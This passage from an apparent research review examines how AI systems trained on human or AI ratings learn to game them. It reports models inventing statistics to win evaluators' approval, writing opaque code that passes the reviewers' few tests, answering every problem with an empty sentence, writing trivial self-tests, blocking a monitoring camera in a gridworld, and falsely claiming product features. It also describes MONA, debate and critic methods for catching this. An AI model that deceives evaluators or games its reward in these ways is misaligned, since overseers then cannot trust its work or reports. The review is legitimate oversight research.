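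This increase in AI-written code did not cause the many visible failures that would be expected if reviewers passed whatever looked competent. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. Engineers merged AI-written pull requests as often as others of similar size by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues describe the overall merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

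This is evidence against the idea that polish leads experts to accept bad work, but it is weaker than it seems because human reviewers were doing less of the judging. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Human approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so they rose from roughly 56% to 70% of those a person reviewed. However, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge, so reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny.

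Other data on this point conflict. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than pull requests from people, yet were merged faster on average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines fell, both for changes written with AI and for those written without it, and takes this as a possible sign of reduced attention. That measure would also fall if changes merely grew longer, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied, where the median rose from 35 lines to 61.

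The steady merge and revert rates are barely relevant to foresight, because a reviewer can read and test the finished code and so is mostly checking, not predicting. Reverts and quick fixes also reflect only the faults that surface soon. As an invented example, if 2% of changes contained a fault that shows within two weeks and 5% contained one that shows after a year, AI could double the second figure to 10% without changing the early revert rate. He and colleagues say that their measures cover a short period and miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain, and they claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

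A merged change can also be correct but pointless, and nobody reverts a feature just because no customer wanted it. Similarly, the raters of arithmetic solutions passed steps that were true but useless. He and colleagues checked whether engineers had inflated their numbers by splitting work into smaller pieces and found no sign of it, but they state that they did not measure what the extra code accomplished.

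The researchers also found that using AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Changes to old code are the most likely to disturb something written years earlier, so they require the most foresight from engineers. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the researchers cannot tell which difference explains the gap. The company's records might allow a better test. Someone could check whether, among the changes approved in 2025, the ones reviewers liked best needed the least rewriting over the next two years.

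### Why voters prefer what they prefer

Except for the 2023 test of assertive answers, in which researchers varied the tone themselves, the evidence on length and tone comes from observing people's choices, which are recorded without reasons. For example, a user who asks whether she can reuse steel bolts after a fire might prefer the longer of two answers. Its 300 extra words may explain how heat softens tempered steel and how to test for it, or they may restate the question and wish her luck. Her vote is recorded the same way in either case.

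Correcting for length removes the credit for useful explanation as well as for padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of an answer that is longer and better because it sets out its reasoning. If the extra length is mostly padding, the uncorrected ranking places wordy models too high, but if it is mostly explanation, the corrected ranking places thorough models too low. It isn't possible to tell from the votes alone which ranking is more accurate, and the answer probably differs between search, chat and code.

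Asking voters for their reasons would help only partly, since people usually don't notice when they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. An experimenter could lengthen randomly chosen answers without adding content and see whether those answers win more often. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. To test a step in a long project, the experimenter would also have to follow the project long enough to learn which version of the step had helped.

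## Training experiments: what policies learn from such ratings

On short tasks with known answers, researchers can check immediately whether highly rated work is good. They can train a model on ratings, ask people to judge its output, and compare those judgements with the correct answers. Unlike leaderboard votes, which show what people like, these experiments show how the work changes when a model learns to satisfy those preferences. Their weakness is that a rater who misjudges a short task could usually have got it right with more time or skill, which is often not true of someone judging one step of a two-year project.

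### Persuading readers and programmers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, makes them more convincing without making them more correct. In RLHF, developers train a model, called the policy, to score well with a reward model that has learned from people's ratings. Wen and colleagues suspected that a policy that learns to exploit weaknesses in the reward model might exploit the same weaknesses in people.

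The experiments used two tasks. In the reading task, the policy had to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program for a contest-style problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on the judgements of people who had assessed arguments about this kind of question without a time limit, and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The programming task had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched how programmers checked such code and found that they mostly wrote and ran two or three simple tests. Training therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This rule agreed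 with people's verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as people's verdicts agreed with each other (0.63).

People working under time limits judged the work only after training and never supplied a training signal. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. For 250 questions per task, both groups judged work from before and after training without knowing which was which.

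| Training signal | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct work barely changed. The last column, the false positive rate, covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates are comparable. Suppose that half of all answers are wrong and that evaluators approve 80% of the right ones. With the Chatbot Arena figures, an approved answer would have a 63% chance of being right before training and a 53% chance afterwards. Approval would then be almost useless as a sign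 of correctness, because any answer would have a 50% chance of being right.

In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. Their overall approval rose by only 6 points while their approval of wrong answers rose by 24, so they probably rejected more of the right answers than before. More persuasive arguments can't fully explain that, since they should have raised approval of right answers too.

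The evaluators' mistakes rose after the model was trained, even though they were trying. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the earlier work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers and about three-quarters of the readers made more mistakes, so the rise didn't come from just a few people.

### How the wrong answers got through

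Before training, the model often undermined its own wrong answers. It might argue for answer A in detail and then defend answer B, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments stuck to one answer. Both versions made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. In one case it backed a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Features such as a coherent story and specific detail are what the psychology experiments would lead one to expect.

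Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. On one problem, the earlier program kept its faulty logic in a clearly separate function, where an evaluator could find the mistake by reading. The trained model's program consisted of nested loops and conditions, so the evaluators gave up on reading it and relied on their tests, which it passed. It passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

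The programming reward came from running two tests and ignored readability, so it could not have favoured tangled code for its own sake. The code probably became less legible because nothing protected its legibility. In the reading task, the reward models scored the arguments themselves, so training could directly favour convincing ones. A long project could suffer from both problems, and its work could become less legible even without pressure to persuade anyone.

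The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues designed the reward to copy the evaluators' habit of running a few simple tests, so a model trained on it was likely to do well when evaluators ran such tests. This reasonably imitates what happens when raters have predictable habits, but someone who checked the code another way might have caught many more errors.

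The reading task has a different problem. The passages run to about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,750 words, and finishing one in three minutes means reading about five times as fast as most people do. The evaluators had to skim and then decide whether to trust the argument. It is also unclear how much of the passage the policy and the reward models were given. The paper lists the question and the answer options as training inputs for this task, but not the passage, yet its examples include arguments that quote real fragments of it. A reward model without the passage couldn't tell invented evidence from real evidence, and could only score how convincing it sounded. The rise in false positives would then be less surprising, and closer to the case of a rater who cannot check.

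Wen and colleagues also report that after training, evaluators in the reading task were more often completely confident in wrong answers. They advise caution about the confidence ratings, which the payment scheme in the programming task could have inflated. A correct verdict paid \$9 with full confidence and \$4 with 75% confidence, while a wrong verdict paid \$1 or \$2. Evaluators who thought a verdict more likely right than wrong would therefore have earned the most on average by claiming full confidence.

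### Training on the right answer instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the same kind of model only for correctness, which meant choosing the right answer in the reading task and passing all the tests in the programming task. They then had people judge its answers to a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, and both overall approval and approval of wrong answers rose much less than with the human-like rewards. The misleading answers therefore depended on what the training rewarded, not on reinforcement learning alone.

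However, the control model's arguments were not very good, because the reward ignored them and training did nothing to improve them. As a result, evaluators of the reading task often said they were unsure. In the programming task, evaluators' confidence matched the truth better than before. Outcome-based feedback thus produced more correct work, though readers found it hard to judge. Human-like ratings led to work that readers accepted easily but that was no more correct.

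One would expect this result from Uesato and colleagues' advice to reward outcomes where a reliable measure of success exists. It doesn't help where there is no such measure, because the control requires answers that a rater of a long project doesn't have.

In earlier work, researchers trained a model to write flawed code when it saw a secret cue, and detected this behavior with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% means guessing. When Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their own trained model, it did little better than guessing. What their model had learned did not resemble planted sabotage closely enough for the same kind of detector to find it.

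The models had seven billion parameters, which was small even for their time, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. A current system would solve many of these problems and would less often have to rely on persuasion, but it might well be more persuasive on problems it could not solve. The evaluators mainly lacked time. The makers of the reading questions had established the right answers by asking three to five people with no time limit.

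### Scoring mathematical reasoning

A process reward model might seem harder to fool because it scores each step of a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against each of two such models, one that predicts and one that checks, in the terms used earlier. The first, from Skywork, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed. The second, from the Qwen family, looks for the first wrong step.

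Skywork's overall score for a solution was its estimate after the last step, and Qwen's was the lowest score it gave any step. Tiwari and colleagues trained the policy, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. The overall score was the policy's only reward. They separately recorded how many final answers were right.

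As the policy trained against the Skywork scorer, its average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%. If the scores were accurate probabilities of success, an average of 0.8 would mean that about 80% of the solutions were correct.

To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had it solve problems from the 2025 competition, which it had not practised on, and then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. Any improvement in the reasoning should survive this, while a learned trick of wording should not. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. The share of the gain that came from style was therefore

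$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The remaining 57% isn't necessarily better mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues call it the content component, but rewording also preserves many features that have little to do with correctness, such as how elaborate a solution is. They say this scorer encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning. The policy may have made some progress that fell short of a right answer, which final-answer accuracy would miss. On the training problems, at least, very little of the gain in score translated into correct solutions.

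### Style tests that found nothing

Before any training, both scorers had seemed indifferent to style. Tiwari and colleagues took existing solutions and reworded them, padded them, shortened them or changed the order within a step, and the average score fell by no more than 0.04 for either scorer. Rewording alone cost the Skywork scorer's solutions 0.02 on average, whereas it cost the trained policy's solutions 0.169. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the style tests used a Skywork scorer with seven billion parameters and the training used one with 1.5 billion.)

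A developer could test raters for a bias towards polish before training, get a reassuring result, and still end up with a policy that has learned to exploit polish. A test on ordinary solutions covers only common variations in style, but training generates large numbers of solutions and reinforces whichever score highest, so it can find rare combinations of wording that no tester would think to try. In the earlier arithmetic, for example, the irresistible format did little harm among ten candidates but a lot among a thousand.

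The tests on faulty reasoning were less reassuring. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted an unfounded assumption into a solution, the Qwen scorer lowered its score by 0.78 on average and the Skywork scorer by only 0.15. When they removed the question, the Skywork score fell by 0.20 and the Qwen score by 0.07. Drops this small make some sense for a scorer that looks for local mistakes, but they are odd for one that estimates the chance of success, which depends on what the solution is supposed to solve. The paper is inconsistent about a related test that paired each solution with the wrong question. According to the text, Skywork caught the mismatch and Qwen largely missed it, but the table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen (0.32 against 0.20).

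### One empty sentence

When trained against the Qwen scorer, the policy reached the maximum score of 1.0 within the first 100 rounds, and its accuracy fell to zero. It had stopped attempting the problems and answered every question with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that looks for mistakes has nothing to mark down. Because a solution's score is its lowest step score, each added line is also another chance to fail. If each line of real mathematics had a 95% chance of passing, a ten-line solution would pass only about 60% of the time, while the empty sentence would always pass.

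Uesato and colleagues' raters also approved useless steps, but their policy still had to answer the question. Here the policy learned to repeat the useless step for every problem. On the aeroplane project, the equivalent might be an agent that keeps proposing to review the design assumptions. Each proposal is sensible and free of errors, but the wing never gets built. To mark a proposal down, the rater has to foresee what it would contribute to the rest of the task, which careful checking alone can't show.

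Both results come from a very weak policy, though, which started with almost no right answers, so training had hardly any correct solutions to reinforce. The model from the theory section shows how much this matters. There, value $V$ and presentation $P$ vary equally among the candidates. Suppose instead that the candidates are nearly all equally bad, so that value varies only $s$ times as much as presentation. The share of the selection pressure that goes towards value is then

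$$\frac{a^2 s^2}{a^2 s^2 + b^2}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $s = 0.1$, this share is under 2%, compared with 64% when value and presentation vary equally. So when a system almost never succeeds, a good rater is about as ineffective as a rater with $a = 0.1$ whose candidates vary equally in value and presentation. A stronger policy, able to solve a third of the problems, might have learned to solve more of them from the same scorers. Testing this would show how much of the failure is due to the scorers, but Tiwari and colleagues did not do so. The collapse against the Qwen scorer seems to depend less on the policy's weakness, since a sentence that can't lose points is a safe choice for a strong policy too.

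Neither run was process-based feedback in the full sense. The scorers looked at individual steps, but the policy received a single number for the whole solution, so they served as weak judges of finished work. MONA would have made no difference, because the whole solution was in effect one step. The Skywork scorer also had little left to foresee, because its score counted only after the last step, when the solution was complete and anybody with the answer key could check it.

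### Tests that a model writes for itself

The MONA experiments compare two ways of training on the same ratings. In one experiment, described earlier, a model writes tests for a program and then the program itself, and it can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial to pass.

Farquhar and colleagues used 649 simple programming problems for training and set 500 aside. The policy was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was already good at such problems, so they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. This left room for improvement, but they think it also subtly affected what the model tried during training.

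An untrained copy of the same model rated the tests. Its instructions were to give each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 points if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise, then average the scores. The program's reward was the share of its own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The rating of the tests counted a tenth as much as the program's reward.

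Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also counted towards writing the tests. After 300 to 400 rounds both agents wrote mostly sensible code, but the ordinary agent's tests were narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word in a sentence, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a blank space. After about 500 rounds the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Calling Python's sorting function would have added eight characters and reduced its score by 0.016 points. Later it wrote programs that always returned the same constant.

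MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on proper tests that they never saw. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times, with the same ratings throughout. Rating the ordinary agent's own tests did not stop it from cheating, because ten copies of a correct but trivial test earn full marks under the instructions and make the second step easy.

The rater in this task had little foresight by design. It was not asked to judge how much the tests would help in writing good code, which is what an approval is supposed to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues take the result as evidence that approval can be far from perfect and still produce a capable agent.

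But the approval may not have taught the agent much. The MONA agent's code improved because the reward for the second step was based on an immediate outcome, the result of running the code. The approval mainly had to keep the tests from getting worse in the meantime, and the untrained model's tests were already mostly correct, if somewhat narrow. The experiment shows that weak ratings can preserve a decent first step. Teaching a good step that the model doesn't already take is harder, and most steps in a long project would have no reward like the one for the code.

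The ratings may not have been what preserved the tests. Lindner suspected that the rater also rewarded thorough tests, which fits the rater's instructions, since they end by describing the score as a measure of the "overall quality and effectiveness" of the tests. But he also told Filan that a rater that scored only correctness would not have led to trivial tests under MONA, because the model didn't start out writing them and nothing would have pushed it towards them.

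An accident in another of the paper's tasks suggests that a model's habits before training can matter a lot. A model had to summarise loan applications, and a second model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In one run Farquhar and colleagues got the sign of the penalty wrong, which rewarded such mentions. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still didn't mention nationality openly, probably because it had already avoided the subject before training. If a model's behaviour can persist when the ratings reward the opposite, good behaviour under weak ratings is poor evidence that the ratings caused it.

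The second step could also be hacked in a way that MONA isn't meant to prevent. A program can pass every test without solving the problem by listing the test inputs and returning the expected output for each. Lindner told Filan that this happened occasionally, for some reason more often under ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the penalty for long code kept it in check. A designer has to think of that penalty in advance.

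### A rater whose foresight is mostly noise

Only one of these experiments varied a rater's foresight directly, and it took place in a toy world. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid containing two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

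Farquhar and colleagues simulated the rater. They calculated how much each situation is worth to an agent that behaves as intended, and used these values as perfect approval. To simulate raters with less foresight, they added random noise to the values. They also varied the number of moves over which the agent was trained to maximize reward, from one move (MONA) to the whole game (ordinary reinforcement learning).

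With perfect approval and one move of lookahead, the agent pushed one box into the hole as intended. With longer lookahead, it learned to block the camera. As noise in the approval increased, the agent with one move of lookahead failed more often, and good performance needed longer lookahead. Even with a lot of noise, though, some length of lookahead let the agent do the task well without cheating. The paper concludes that inaccurate foresight can still work.

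That conclusion needs some care, because the noisiest rater that the paper discusses in detail has practically no foresight about everyday moves. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, so a move towards the goal and a move away from it differ in value by only about 0.02. This rater's noise has a standard deviation of 0.9, so it would prefer the better of two such moves about 50.6% of the time. That makes it the closest thing in any of these experiments to a rater who cannot tell where a step will lead. Approval of that quality could not guide an agent with one move of lookahead. Better performance came from looking further ahead, which lets more real rewards back into the training.

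A developer can make up for raters' poor foresight by training on the real outcomes of a few more steps, provided that the extra steps are too few to complete a hack. In a variant with see-through boxes, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the lookahead (the number of steps whose outcomes count in training) could safely be. Farquhar and colleagues note that in practice nobody will know how complex a hack is, so developers have to choose the lookahead conservatively. If a useful plan takes more steps than the shortest hack, no lookahead will be both safe and long enough to cover the plan.

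Another version of the experiment left out the approval entirely. The agent then needed longer lookahead to learn the task, but it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval. This is probably because random ratings will sometimes be high for a situation that lies on the way to a blocked camera, whereas an agent without approval gets no such push. If that holds more widely, a rater who has no grounds for a rating does less damage by giving every step the same neutral score than by guessing.

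The noise in the gridworld was random and favoured no particular kind of step. Real raters' mistakes mostly aren't random, and the reviewers and voters in earlier sections leaned towards length, confident wording and familiar plans. An agent in a grid can't use wording to make a move sound better than it is. The noise experiments also used exact calculation instead of a trained neural network. When Farquhar and colleagues did train a network on the same game, they gave it perfect approval. Averaged over ten trials, the network trained with MONA learned the intended behaviour, and in a further test MONA corrected a network that had started out always cheating. They left open how a network copes with approval from a rater who sees very little.

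### Raters who could have known

Raters can make mistakes because they lack time, skill or any way to know, and most of these experiments concern the first two. The evaluators in the reading task needed more than three minutes, the people scoring mathematics needed to be better at it, and the rater of the tests needed to be told to check how much they covered. The gridworld is the only experiment in which the ratings contain almost no information about where a move leads. The agent there became useless rather than persuasive because it had no means of persuading anyone.

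Training optimizes for the ratings it receives, whatever the reason they are inaccurate. If raters without foresight rely on the same cues as hurried ones, such as a consistent argument with specific figures, training should push the policy in the same direction. Reviewers of AI research ideas seem to have done something similar when they assumed that a proposed method would work. In that sense the results of Wen and colleagues carry over to long projects, and they may understate the problem, because a hurried reader has at least skimmed the passage and her verdict contains some information about the truth.

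Lack of foresight is also harder to detect than haste. Wen and colleagues could measure how far their evaluators had been misled because the right answers existed. A developer who worries that her raters are rushed can have someone check a sample of their ratings slowly. But if a step's value depends on the next six months of work, the person checking has to guess too.

However, the reading task is an unusually bad case, because the policy had only two possible answers and argued for one of them, with no penalty for inventing evidence. Someone rating a real step can look at the project's files, ask for the data sheet, and reject a proposal whose sources don't exist.

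A direct test would need a task in which raters cannot see where a step leads, but somebody can later find out. Filan suggested to Lindner that a Go program could be trained with MONA, taking the approval for each move from a model that judges positions as well as a 5-dan amateur, a strong player but far below professionals. The theorem about experts guarantees, on its assumptions, that the program would play at least as well as the amateur, and the experiment would show how much better it gets. Lindner, who called this a great experiment, expects that the program would miss some exceptionally good moves but might still become significantly better than any human if the approval were good enough. Since every game has a winner, researchers could also count how often the moves that the amateur-level model rates highest turn out to lose.

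A Go move comes without a justification, so the experiment would measure the loss caused by missing foresight but not the effect of persuasion. Including persuasion would require the program to write an argument for each move and a person of about that strength to read it before rating the move. Farquhar and colleagues mention letting an agent explain its actions before the rater scores them, but warn that this can make hacking within a single step more likely.

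## Experiments that give raters explanations, critics or simulated results

A rater who cannot tell where a step leads might judge it better with help. The agent could explain why the step is worth taking, a second model could look for faults in it, or a simulator could show its probable results. This help may improve her foresight or let her check more of the claims made in the step. It may also just give her a more persuasive text to react to, so that her ratings rise without becoming more accurate.

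### Six ways to produce an approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways a rater could arrive at the approval that MONA needs, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the email to the bolt supplier.

| Source of the approval | What the score for the email depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. The rater's own plan | Whether the answer would help her if she finished the design herself |
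| 2. The rater's prediction | How useful she expects the answer to be if the agent carries on |
| 3. A stronger predictor | What a prediction market or a hired research team expects |
| 4. A simulation that the rater completes | How the wing does when she finishes the design in a simulator |
| 5. A simulation that the agent completes | How the wing does when the agent finishes the design in a simulator |
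| 6. A replay of the real project | How the real wing does in its load test |

Approval depends more on outcomes further down the list, so the agent can learn good strategies that nobody foresaw, but the rater has less reason to believe that what it learned is good. The first method limits the agent to plans that the rater could carry out alone. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be right in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than producing and executing one, and they used it in their main experiments. The third works only if the predictor is aligned with the rater. The fourth rules out hacks that the rater would almost never complete, but the agent still gains by nudging her towards one that she might complete without noticing. With the fifth, the agent at least has no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. The sixth is ordinary reinforcement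 learning.

In their loan-application task, Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes. After each first step, a second model, kept frozen during training, finished the task, and the reward it earned became the approval for that step. Multi-step reward hacking quickly returned, even though the agent was still optimising only one step ahead. Freezing the second model removes the agent's incentive to coordinate with its own later self, but the agent still gains from influencing what the frozen model does next. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the rater, not on its actual consequences. Under that rule, an aid can affect approval only through the rater's judgement.

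### When the agent explains its own step

The cheapest aid is an explanation from the agent, which MONA allows despite the risk of single-step hacking.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, received some form of AI advice, and chose again. In one condition, a set-up known as consultancy, a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it while the participant asked it questions. Accuracy in this condition went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no real change.

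That number shows how much the truth helped the adviser. Let $t$ be the share of judges who choose the true statement after the adviser argues for it, and $f$ the share who choose the false statement after the adviser argues for that. If the adviser argues each side equally often,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{t + (1 - f)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t - f}{2}$$

The explanations did not help these judges tell true statements from false ones. Accuracy exceeds 50% only if the adviser is more convincing when it is right. At 48.75% accuracy, $t$ was about 2.5 points lower than $f$, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a group of this size.

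An agent in training would usually argue for a step it had chosen itself. The version of consultancy in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is closer to this. A model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, then defended its answer to a weaker model acting as judge, which had to label the answer correct or incorrect. The defence made the judge more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. If training reinforced explanations of this kind, it would reward the system for giving one, whatever the quality of the answer.

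### Adding an opponent

A critic gives the judge a reason to doubt. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, other judges read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

Some of the debate group's gain may be due to chance, because the group happened to start well below 50%. With roughly a hundred judges per condition, its final 57.6% is uncertain by about ten points either way, a range that includes the consultancy group's 48.75%. But a separate group that read debates before a group discussion improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. This rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it was similar in size to the first group's, which makes it more likely that debate really helps. Judges' confidence also became a useful indicator of whether they were right. Among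 all judges who had read a debate on the statement they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

Talking it over afterwards did not help the discussion groups, whose accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after. Combining independent votes worked better, raising groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of language models discuss the debates, after instructing some of them to start from true beliefs and others from false ones. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. Irving and colleagues' 2018 case for debate assumes that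 lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but in the panels of identical models the majority's view prevailed whether or not it was right.

Debate had mixed results with model judges, which would have to supply most ratings because developers need so many. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no prior beliefs, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

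Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. Their judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer. They compared this with consultancy for five pairs of models, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. (For one of the three, a simpler prompt halved the gain.)

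The successful pairs met two conditions that the others did not: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairs that failed, adding a critic reduced the judge's checking by tens of percentage points, because the judge took the objection as testimony and summarised it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are enough to support a hypothesis but not to establish a general rule, and that the successful pairs were also the most capable.

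Where critics worked, they mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The rate of such mistakes fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. A critic of a program might give an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input. In the aeroplane project, a critic could point out that step 12 replaced the steel bolts with titanium ones, and the rater could confirm this in the project's notes within a minute. The email is so hard for her to rate because she lacks this context, which a good critic can find among weeks of work. But if the critic says only that the new alloy will cause trouble during assembly next year, she is left with two opposing predictions.

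Elasky and colleagues also review older studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes made up problems. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to fault but were also better critics. Whether oversight gets easier or harder as models improve depends on which of these abilities improves faster.

### Training against a critic

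Unlike the researchers in these experiments, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters to win, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the ratings.) They trained a model on competition mathematics, with a smaller, frozen model as the judge. In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether to accept its answer, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in favor. In the debate version, a critic first read the solution and argued against it. The critic's reward was $1 - r$, where $r$ was the solver's reward. They trained the same model in both roles and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

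In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider this small gain less important than accuracy staying near its peak. Without an answer key, nobody knows when to stop training, so a method that gets worse after its peak is hard to use.

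In early versions, the critic could write as much as it liked. Its critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. The solver then earned almost nothing, however good its work was. Limiting the critic to at most 150 words prevented this, but it also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle fault. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They point out that the set-up differed, with easier problems and an artificially weakened model.

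The two papers seem to disagree about rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found that letting the two sides answer each other added nothing to a single critique. Kenton and colleagues found that when they weakened the judge, which sped up hacking, giving the solver an extra turn to answer its critic made up for it. Both may be right, because the first result concerns models that nobody had trained to exploit the judge, and the second concerns models under training pressure to do so. Testing an aid before training can therefore understate its value, just as the earlier tests of mathematical scorers understated how much style could affect scores.

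In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate, instead of adding a critic. Elasky and colleagues describe this method as optimising for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. It might have kept the programs readable in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The method suits work such as the oddly shaped bracket, whose strength a program can prove. It would do less for the email, since no verifier can check whether asking the question is the best use of the next week.

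In the experiments by Elasky and Kenton and their colleagues, the judge had to decide whether a finished answer was correct. No one has tested any of these aids with a judge who must predict how much a step will help an unfinished project.

### Showing raters simulated consequences

The simulated designs in the list try to supply foresight directly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this approach on chatbots that advise shoppers. They argue that a user who rates advice on the spot is rating her own prediction of how things will turn out, which the advice has shaped, so training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for making her too optimistic. In their method, a model simulates what she does next and what comes of it before the advice is rated. The simulator doesn't see the conversation when it works out whether a television has the resolution she wanted, so the chatbot can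 influence which television she buys but not whether the simulator finds that it has that resolution.

The chatbots could see a table of product features that the shopper could not. Her true utility was −1 if she bought an item that lacked a feature she required, 0 if she bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price for a suitable item divided by the price she paid. Another language model played the shopper and supplied the training ratings. When it rated the chatbot immediately, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution although neither did, while a chatbot trained with simulated results said none of the options had it.

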